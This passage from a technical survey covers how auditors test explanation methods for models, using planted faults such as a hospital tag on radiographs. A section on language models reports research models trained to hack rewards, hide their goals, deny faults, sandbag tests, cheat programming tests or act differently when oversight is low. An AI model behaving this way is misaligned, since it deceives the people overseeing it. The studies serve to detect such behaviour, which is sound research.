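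Faithfulness scores from different suppliers are also hard to compare. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) adjusts such scores for the range each model allows. Even after this adjustment, the best explanation method had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on one language model and 0.44 on another doing the same task.

### Three choices behind every measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what the explanation means. An explanation that names the tag could mean that the output depends on the tag, or that the tag is enough to produce the output. In the example above, the tag is nearly enough to produce the output, but the output barely depends on it.

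They describe each measure by which comparisons it makes, what it counts as a favourable response, and how it combines the results. They rewrote eight published measures this way, including these four:

| Measure | Comparisons | Favourable response | How results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Many random changes to the input | The output changes by the predicted amount | Average |
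| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, replaced by baseline values | Sets with higher attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the named features | The score stays high | Single comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | The score falls | Single comparison |

Under the framework, the auditor has to justify each choice of measure by the form of the explanation, the rules that apply to it and the purpose it serves. The framework does not identify a best measure. It covers only attributions and lists of important features, and only tests that change the input to a fixed model, so it excludes tests that retrain the model.

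Sign-off on the radiograph model depends on whether the tag can change the age group the model assigns to a child. This is a reason to compare each radiograph with a copy that differs only in the tag, and to include children whose bones and tag suggest different ages. Averaging the results over all patients would be a poor summary if the bones and tag agree in most cases. The auditor should report the effect separately for each age group.

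### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply the framework to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notice must state the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and under the official interpretation of the rules, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons.

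The case concerns a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It groups an applicant's data into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. Shapley values divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and the notice names those with the largest shares.

A reference close to the bank's approval threshold makes sense here because the notice explains why the bank refused the applicant and is meant to help people see where they fell short. One of the regulator's examples compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers' illustration used a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor. Comparison with a profile that strong could make a trait look like a reason for refusal even though many approved applicants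 share it.

It is still an open question how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop if only this factor is corrected |
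|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the last column can also mislead, because when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter.

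Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice unresolved, along with the choices of favourable response and combination rule. An auditor can at least compute both rankings. If both produce the same reasons for an applicant, the choice makes no difference to that applicant. If the reasons often differ, the lender should explain why it chose one ranking.

### Running the method on an untrained network

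A method that gives the same explanation for a trained network and a random one cannot reveal what the model learned from training. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests based on this idea. The first replaces the network's parameters with random values, starting at the output and moving back towards the input, and checks whether the heat map changes. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

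Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, gave almost the same map no matter how much of the network was random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Results for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers measured similarity. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. Someone who judged these maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

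*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other methods. Its title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made no correction for the number of tests. The paper proposes running the whole analysis on *B* randomised networks as well as on the real one:

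$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough for a *p*-value just below 0.05. In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. Much of the information was already available in the word representations and survived a pass through random layers.

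This matters for the concept test in the radiograph audit. A hospital tag is a bright, distinctive shape, so even an untrained network might produce activations that separate tagged images from untagged ones. If the classifier is 97% accurate on the hospital's model and 96% accurate on copies with random weights, its accuracy shows little more than that the tag is visible in the images.

### What passing does not prove

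A faithful method can fail the random-network test on an unsuitable task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so the maps for trained and random networks may both correctly highlight it. They built tasks with more than one object, such as pictures of an espresso and a baboon side by side, where only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. Radiographs of a hand on a black background could cause the same problem, so an auditor should use images where the hand and the tag are both visible and compare the scores of the two regions.

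A useless method can also pass the test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that random noise does extremely well on a common version of it, because two unrelated noise maps have little in common. They also show that a good map may keep some of its structure, because randomising the later layers cannot make a region relevant if the early layers don't respond to it, as with the surface of a lake.

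Binder and colleagues then covered image regions with blurred copies, starting with those that each method scored highest, and measured how quickly the output fell. Guided Backpropagation substantially outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the random-network test. They acknowledge that covering regions produces unusual images, so neither ranking is decisive. The random-network test is better suited to raising doubts about a method than to choosing among the methods that pass.

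Random controls have also weakened the case for sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some components fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting points. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of targeted edits to a language model, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. So an auditor who changes a model's output by editing a direction named "hospital tag" should check whether a direction from a randomised autoencoder works just as well.

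### An intervention for each family

An intervention test avoids some of these difficulties because it checks a specific prediction about the model under audit. The table gives a suitable test for each family. The auditor should write down the prediction before running each test.

| Family and intervention | Prediction if the model relies on the tag | Control | Measurement | Main way it misleads |
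|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution: add or erase the tag in the image | Adding it raises the pre-puberty score and erasing it lowers the score | Edit a patch of the same size elsewhere | Signed change in log-odds, and how often the age group changes | The edit leaves a visible trace or changes something else |
| Concepts: add or remove the tag direction in the activations | The score changes much as it does when the auditor edits the image | Random directions of the same length, and an unrelated concept | Change in log-odds, compared with that from the image edit | The new activations never occur on real inputs |
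| Training data: retrain without the influential examples | Reliance on the tag falls | Remove equally many random examples from the same class | Reliance on the tag, averaged over several training runs | The remaining examples teach the same shortcut |
| Prototypes: alter the region that matches the prototype | For a claimed match on the wrist, changing the wrist has little effect on the age group | Alter an equally large region outside the match, including the tag | Change in similarity and in log-odds | The match also depends on pixels outside the marked region |

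DeGrave, Janizek and Lee give a good example of an input edit in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Heat maps of their chest-radiograph models often highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right, which differed in style between the COVID-positive and COVID-negative data. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected directions. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so pasting alone is unlikely to explain the change.

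Some shortcuts are harder to edit by hand. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to add or remove pacemakers, chest drains and the rulers that appear beside skin lesions. To check whether such edits measure a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, they trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the patients with the diagnosis also had the suspected shortcut. The table shows the average size of the change in predicted probability when they edited the shortcut.

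| Shortcut and diagnosis | 100% | 75% | 50% (balanced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker, enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest drain, collapsed lung | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Ruler, malignant lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The effect rises with the strength of the shortcut, as it should, but it isn't zero for the balanced classifiers, which had no reason to use the shortcut. The average signed change, which lets increases and decreases cancel, was close to zero for the balanced pacemaker classifier. In the most biased pacemaker classifier, removing a pacemaker lowered the predicted probability by 0.40 and adding one raised it by 0.26. The signed change is therefore the better measure here, because it separates a consistent effect of the pacemaker from general disturbance by the editing.

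For an edit to the activations, the auditor can replace the amount of "tag" in a radiograph with the amount that is typical of untagged ones:

$$a' = a + (m - a\cdot v)\,v$$

Here *v* is the concept direction with length 1, and *m* is the average of *a* · *v* over untagged radiographs. In the two-activation layer from the section on concepts, *v* was (0.6, 0.8), and the average activations were (4, 5) for tagged images and (1, 1) for untagged ones, so *m* is 1.4 and the edit moves (4, 5) exactly to (1, 1). If the edit changes the output about as much as erasing the tag from the image does, and edits along random directions do not, the concept direction probably represents what the model uses. If the edit has a much larger effect than erasing the tag, the direction may also represent features of young bones.

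Retraining can test two claims. Retraining after erasing every tag, as described earlier, tests whether the model learned its shortcut from the tags. A suitable control is to erase patches of the same size from another corner. Retraining without the 100 most influential radiographs tests whether the influence method ranked them correctly in this one case, whereas the retraining score evaluates a method over many random subsets. If hundreds of tagged images remain, the auditor may need to remove larger groups to see any effect. Both tests use newly trained models, so they are evidence about the training data and procedure more than about the deployed network.

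For prototypes, blurring the matched wrist is a crude test, because any damage to the image might reduce the similarity. A better test is to replace the wrist with one from a teenager of similar hand size, and to use a wrist from another young child as the control. Both edits leave a seam, but only the teenager's wrist changes the apparent age of the bones. If both edits have the same effect on the predicted age group, and erasing the tag has a much larger effect, the explanation pointed to the wrong feature.

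### Why an intervention may still not decide

Editing an input or its activations may produce something unlike anything the model normally processes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common edits to activations often do this. Some of the resulting differences are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs. Suppose the auditor adds the full tag direction to a radiograph that already has a tag, moving its activations from (4, 5) to (7, 9). If part of the network switches on only when the second activation exceeds 8, the output could change through a pathway that no real radiograph uses. Checking that each edited activation falls within the range of real ones would catch this case, but it could miss unusual combinations of values within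 that range.

A network may also have a backup mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal units both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Switching off one unit doesn't change the output. An explanation that includes only the first unit reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one that includes only the second. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. Turning one unit on while the input is off shows that the unit can produce the output by itself.

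The same reasoning shows why the auditor should both erase and add the tag. Assume that the model can rely on the tag, the bones or some combination of them:

| What the model requires for "pre-puberty" | Erase the tag from a young child's radiograph | Add the tag to a teenager's radiograph |
|---|---|---|
| Tag only | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Bones only | No change | No change |
| Either cue | No change | Answer changes |
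| Both cues | Answer changes | No change |

An auditor who only erased tags could not distinguish a model that can use either tags or bones from one that uses only bones. Real networks can have more than two routes, and a backup route may work only for some patients, so nobody can be sure in advance which edits will reveal every route. If several mechanisms still fit the results, the report should list them.

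An edit that changes several things at once is the hardest problem to notice. Weng and colleagues warn that their generator could alter signs of the disease along with the pacemaker, since the two occur together in its training data. They limit the area that can change, but some edits still change too much. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that a standard technique for changing a finding on a chest radiograph also shifted attributes related to the patient's race and sex. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) objects more generally that using a generator means explaining one black box with another, and proposes constructing the edits from evidence in the classifier itself. This avoids the correlations the generator learned, but makes the test less independent of the explanation.

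A pasted hospital tag needs no generator, but erasing it may leave a smooth rectangle, and images from the same hospital may share other characteristics. The auditor can separate two suspected cues by changing each of them alone and then both together. Suppose that tagged images also have higher contrast, and that editing radiographs of teenagers gives these invented average log-odds of "pre-puberty":

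| | Ordinary contrast | Hospital's contrast |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| Tag | −2.5 | 2.0 |

The contrast raises the log-odds by at least 4, while the tag raises them by at most 1. If the auditor had compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells, they would have attributed the effect to the tag, though it comes mostly from the contrast.

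## How often auditors find faults with these methods

An auditor can separate the tag from the contrast only after thinking of both. To measure how often auditors notice faults that nobody has pointed out, researchers plant a fault in a model, give auditors explanations of the model's outputs, and record whether they find the fault. In recent studies, the auditor is often an AI agent.

### Three families tested on the same faults

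The study behind the running example offers the most direct comparison. Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps, TCAV and influence functions on the same faulty models. They planted the hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background, each in one class of the training data. They did this with the hand radiographs, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They confirmed which models had the fault using the score from the first section, the chance that adding the signal changes the answer to the planted class.

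They measured three things:

- detection, or whether a faulty model's explanation points to the signal on images that contain it;
- cause for concern, or whether the explanations of a faulty and a sound model differ on images without the signal, which are the images an unsuspecting auditor may well be looking at;
- false alarms, or whether a sound model's explanation also points to the signal on images that contain it.

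They scored heat maps with a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, scores above 0.75 are high and scores of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak. The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hands, faulty model | Hands, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
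| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

If the model relies on the tag, an auditor who suspects the tag will probably see it highlighted. But the sound models' maps also resembled the ideal map, and for the plain gradient on dog images they resembled it more than the faulty models' maps did. A highlighted tag is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. The similarity measure may exaggerate this problem, because the ideal map is mostly black and a faint map could score fairly well without highlighting the tag.

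Heat maps did much worse on blur. The faulty models' maps for hands scored only 0.13 to 0.21, even when the image contained the blur.

On untagged hands, the maps of faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert an auditor to an unknown signal. A similarity of 0.35 is weak by their own rule, so the maps did differ, but an auditor has only one model's maps to look at. Two sound models trained from different random starts might also differ as much, and nothing in a map of an untagged hand would point to a tag.

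TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it did not flag them in sound models. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they looked only at the six bone regions, the scores of faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. They also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so nobody has to name any. ACE isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

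Influence functions responded to all three signals. When the new image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained it for a faulty model than for a sound one. But the faulty model's top-ranked images also came from the right class more often. Under a common quality check for such rankings, that is a good sign, so an auditor relying on the check would have trusted the faulty model more.

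### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told half the groups about possible spurious signals. About half of the participants had trained a model before, and about a quarter had no familiarity with machine learning. These were the median answers:

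| Explanation shown | Not told: sound model | Not told: faulty model | Told: sound model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Unwarned participants did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any method, and among warned participants, only the TCAV users did. Heat maps and TCAV scores helped the unwarned participants somewhat, since their median rating fell from 4 for the sound model to 3 for the faulty one. But a 3 indicates hesitation, and the model would probably have stayed in use. With influential training images, the medians did not differ between the two models.

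These participants saw one kind of explanation and, unlike a professional auditor, could not check a suspicion by erasing a tag or asking for more data. The study is therefore better evidence of what explanations reveal at first sight than of what a full audit would find.

An earlier experiment suggests that people rely on visible prediction errors instead. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. When a model relied on the background, the heat maps clearly highlighted it, yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 for the three methods tested, and some participants still recommended the model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, although wrong labels barely changed the heat maps. Most had noticed that the predictions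 were wrong. Auditors would get no such clue from the radiograph model on the hospital's own images, because the tag leads it to the right answer.

### What newer methods have changed

Later work has made it easier to find a signal that the auditor has not named in advance. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the segments of sound recordings that best explain a classifier's decisions, have several audio-language models describe them in words, and use another language model to pick out recurring concepts. A person then reviews a short list of these concepts instead of hours of audio.

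For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) screens candidate shortcuts before spending effort on edited inputs. It looks at cases where the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, and measures how often the model still gives the label associated with the cue:

$$r_{\text{present}} = P\big(\hat y = \text{pre-puberty} \;\big|\; \text{tag present},\ y \neq \text{pre-puberty}\big)$$

For the radiographs, *y* is the correct group and *ŷ* is the model's answer. If the rate with the cue is significantly higher than the rate without it, the cue goes on to the next stage. The screen needs no new images, but it fails on the running example because no older child in the training data has a tag. The auditor would first have to paste tags into some of the older children's radiographs.

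Adebayo and colleagues considered the hardest case to be one where the auditor has only images without the signal. That case also looks less hopeless now, because Bacha and George found their red square by starting from a misclassified image of a sheep that lacked it. For signals that people can't see, an auditor who knows which attribute to compare can try the heat-map comparison of Achara and colleagues.

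Concept tests have become better at telling a faulty model from a sound one. *ICON decomposition* examined skin-cancer classifiers that had learned to treat a microscope artefact as a sign of melanoma. Its method clearly distinguished a faulty classifier from a clean one, while three other concept methods showed only subtle and inconsistent differences. The method was also designed to avoid attributing the fault to a concept, such as a timestamp, that merely occurs alongside the artefact in the auditor's images. The auditor still has to include the artefact in the list of concepts to test.

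These experiments provide evidence about what the methods can reveal, but they don't show whether people who haven't been warned would now reject the faulty model more often.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

In a blind auditing game in 2025, Anthropic gave human teams a language model with a hidden objective. The model had been trained to exploit its reward system and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This is encouraging, but with four teams the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people also cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer. In another game that year, teams limited to prompting could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming in tests.

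AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the audit many times. It has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that display it or on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model, submits ten guesses and succeeds if any is right.

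By default, the agent could only chat with the model. In each of the other 12 settings it also had one extra tool. These are the average success rates for some of the settings:

| Setting | Success |
|---|---|
| Text completion with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
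| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In a March 2026 post on an earlier version of the experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues reported success rates of about 37% with chat alone and over 50% with the best tools, so the overall results have changed little.

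The three best tools all work by prompting the target model. A second language model writes a wide variety of prompts, the target model responds to each, and the agent reads the responses. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the target model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent could then compare how the model treated those users with how it treated other people.

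Tools that read or change activations had mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent scored 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with them than with chat alone. An auditor can't know in advance which of these cases a real model resembles. Results for single behaviours varied even more. On the easier models, a sparse autoencoder raised detection of scepticism about AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but several other tools did better.

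Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so these figures give detection rates but no false-alarm rate. An agent allowed ten guesses could easily report a fault in a model that has none.

### Why accurate output often did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained the right clue, and found that good clues often did not lead to a correct answer. They describe three reasons for this.

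The agent never used plain text completion, a useful tool, in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could set the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would have produced anyway. Generating the prompts automatically avoids this, which explains much of the gap in the table.

Some tools also distracted the agent from better leads. Models steered towards honesty reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those faults. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as when it had only chat.

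Finally, the agent could have the evidence but not understand it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, a radiologist could read "high-contrast corner" in a list of 50 features and not think of a tag. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might well miss fewer of these clues.

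A clue can also be accurate and redundant. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, make this precise. They trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules, such as answering yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. An agent saw ten inputs with the model's answers, sometimes with a tool's output, and predicted the answers to new inputs. They prove that the best achievable accuracy can't rise by more than

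$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where *Y* is the model's answer to a new input *X*, *W* is the tool's output, *D* is the ten known cases and *V* is the model's own explanation. *I* measures how much *W* reveals about *Y* beyond the rest. It is zero if the tool only repeats what the agent could have read elsewhere.

When the models explained their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based feature attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, while sparse autoencoders and two other kinds of internal tool gave no reliable benefit. The gradient scores tracked which fields decided the answer. The other tools mostly reflected which fields and values were in the input, so they showed what the model represented rather than what it used.

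### CHIVE: predicting the effect of an edit

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to read from activations, because narrow training can leave obvious traces. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore studied behaviours nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, collects a model's responses to ordinary prompts, flags odd ones, and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30.

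An AI agent then read the original conversation and estimated whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Agents with any of these tools did no better than agents that only read the conversation. The result held for two target models and for agents built on three companies' models, and an overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools did not change it.

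The outputs influenced the agents, but the misleading cases offset the helpful ones. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but these were often already visible in the conversation. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who can query the model can run the edit and skip the prediction, so their test is a stand-in for cases where no such check exists. They add that most of the behaviours they tested were simple mistakes, whereas Anthropic uses these tools in its published safety assessments to study things like a model hiding misconduct, which may be easier to find in activations. Those assessments also tend to concern what a model believed, not what would have changed its behaviour. But a statement that a model "thought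 its action was legitimate" reassures people only if the model would have refrained had it thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention, and reporting separately what the transcript already showed. That seems right to me for any audit that uses these tools.

### Planted biases in clinical models

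The closest language-model counterpart to the radiograph audit is *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026). Wang, Bau and Wallace trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor received ten biased answers, questioned the model, and could consult three internal tools. A second model rated the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5.

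Across 163 models, the auditor recovered the racial bias best and the age bias worst. All three tools helped with race, but steering towards honesty lowered the score for age by 0.21. Without tools, the auditor did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias openly (a correlation of 0.79). Models that apply a bias without writing it down are therefore harder to audit, and auditors most need effective tools for them.

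Wang and colleagues also found that the way researchers plant a fault affects how well the tools appear to work. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method because the originals had lost some of their general ability. One of the internal tools that had seemed useless improved most where that ability recovered most. Some of the disappointing results above may therefore come from damaged test models. In the clinical models, the pattern depended on the bias. More capable models revealed more about the racial bias, while models that were better at chat revealed less about the gender bias.

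### Do combinations do better?

Most studies so far test a single method, or one tool added to ordinary questioning of the model. Fewer studies test combinations of methods, and most of those don't measure whether auditors find faults.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Their 32 students worked with film reviews and with tabular personal data used to predict income. In the forward test, students studied explained cases, then predicted outputs for new ones. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with its explanation and predicted the output for an edited version. The explanations came from four methods: LIME, prototypes, Anchor (rules that nearly guarantee an output) and decision boundary (step-by-step changes that reverse the output). A composite method showed all four together. The table gives the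 change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

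Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant, and with 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance alone. The composite gave no definite gain anywhere, but the margins of error are 8 to 13 points either way, so it could still have a useful effect. Students rated it among the best explanations, but their ratings did not predict whether they answered correctly, so an auditor who reads four explanations may feel better informed without being so.

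Other combinations have done better. *EXMOS* (2024) asked healthcare experts to improve a prediction model by adjusting its training data. Those who saw explanations of both the data and the model improved the model significantly more than those who saw either kind alone, although the combination could overwhelm them at first. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) tested two kinds of edited image, one showing changes that alter an image classifier's output and one showing changes that don't. People predicted the output better with both kinds than with the first alone, but the second alone did about as well as both, so the benefit may have come from the second kind rather than the combination. The test of hybrid explanations by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to an audit but had only nine participants.

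*Summarize with Caution*, a Microsoft study by Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), examined how seeing several summaries of one method affects people's confidence. Seven developers saw the usual SHAP ranking, which orders features by the average size of their scores, and then three other rankings of the same scores. Such rankings can differ a lot. If a tag appears on 5 of 100 radiographs and adds 2 to the score each time, its average is 0.1, so it ranks below a wrist feature that always adds or subtracts 0.4. The tag ranks first if features are ordered by the range of their scores.

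The extra rankings made the developers less certain that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because the single ranking had made the developers overconfident. Five of the seven treated disagreements between rankings as something to investigate. One traced a disagreement to outliers in the training data, and another found patients with implausibly low blood pressure. Three became more confident in features that ranked highly in all four rankings. Relying on this agreement is riskier, because the rankings all came from the same scores and would share any error in them. Several developers worried about the time involved. The study did not measure whether anyone's understanding became more accurate.

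No study appears to have tested all four families together. Adebayo and colleagues compared three of them but showed each participant only one kind of explanation, and Hase and Bansal's composite included neither training-data attribution nor a concept-based method. An auditor has good reasons to combine all four in the order suggested earlier, but no measured detection rate for the combination. Measuring one would require a set of radiograph models, some sound and some with planted faults, and auditors who don't know which is which.

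## Weighing the findings together

With no measured detection rate for the combination, the auditor has to decide how much each result should count. Suppose that the heat map for the radiograph model marks the tag and the concept test for "hospital tag" is positive, but tagged training images gain no influence when the auditor adds the tag to a new radiograph. Two results suggest that the model relies on the tag, and one suggests that it doesn't. There are several ways to turn such results into one answer, and each makes an assumption:

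| Way of combining | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Voting | The methods are about equally reliable, and their errors are unrelated |
| Averaging attribution scores | The scores measure the same thing, and their errors cancel out |
| Weighting each method by its agreement with the others | The majority is more likely to be right than a dissenter |
| Training the model until the methods agree | Changing the model is acceptable |
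| Weighing by error rates | Someone has measured how often each method errs on similar models |

Averaging, weighting by agreement and training for agreement have so far been used only for feature attribution. To combine a heat map with a concept test and a list of training images, an auditor can use only voting or error rates.

### Votes and averages

Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, make a good case for voting when a researcher doesn't know which method to trust. In one of their examples, a question has four possible answers, and each of three methods gives the right one a third of the time. Accepting the most common answer, and choosing at random in a tie, is right 29 times in 81 (about 36%). Voting can even help when one method is always right and the other two only guess. The vote is right 9 times in 16, while trusting one method picked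 at random is right half the time.

An auditor usually knows more than this. For example, a negative influence result is weak evidence when the model learned the same shortcut from hundreds of images, but a vote gives it the same weight as a positive concept test. Heesen and colleagues also assume that the methods err independently. They suggest counting methods that almost always agree as one, but don't specify how much correlation would make voting unreliable. In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin replies that a researcher in this position does better on average by withholding judgement when the methods disagree. For an auditor, that would usually mean running another test.

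Votes among attribution methods also discard information. *Fighting the disagreement in Explainable Machine Learning with consensus* (2023) found that voting outperformed rankings and two kinds of mean, although voting ignores the size and sign of the scores. A method would therefore cast the same vote whether it showed the tag lowering the pre-puberty score or raising it.

Averaging keeps the sign of the scores, but +0.4 and −0.4 average to zero, as if neither method had marked the feature. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) adds a penalty when the signs disagree. Averaging also makes explanations more stable. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) proves that a weighted average of two explanations is no more sensitive to small changes in the input than the two are on average. But if both methods use a baseline that contains the tag, both give the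 tag a score near zero, so their average is also near zero, even though it is stable.

*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) combines attributions from several methods, using the weights that optimise a measure of quality. Sometimes this means dropping a method that has failed on a particular image. The combined explanation can be only as good as the measure, and different faithfulness measures can favour different explanations of the same output.

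### Rewarding agreement

*AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) gives more weight to methods that agree with the others. It first converts each method's scores to ranks, because the methods use different scales. To compare two methods on a loan applicant, for example, it finds the other applicants whose explanations are most similar to that applicant's under method A, then checks whether they are also similar under method B. A method's weight is its average agreement with all the others, and the final explanation is the weighted average of the ranks.

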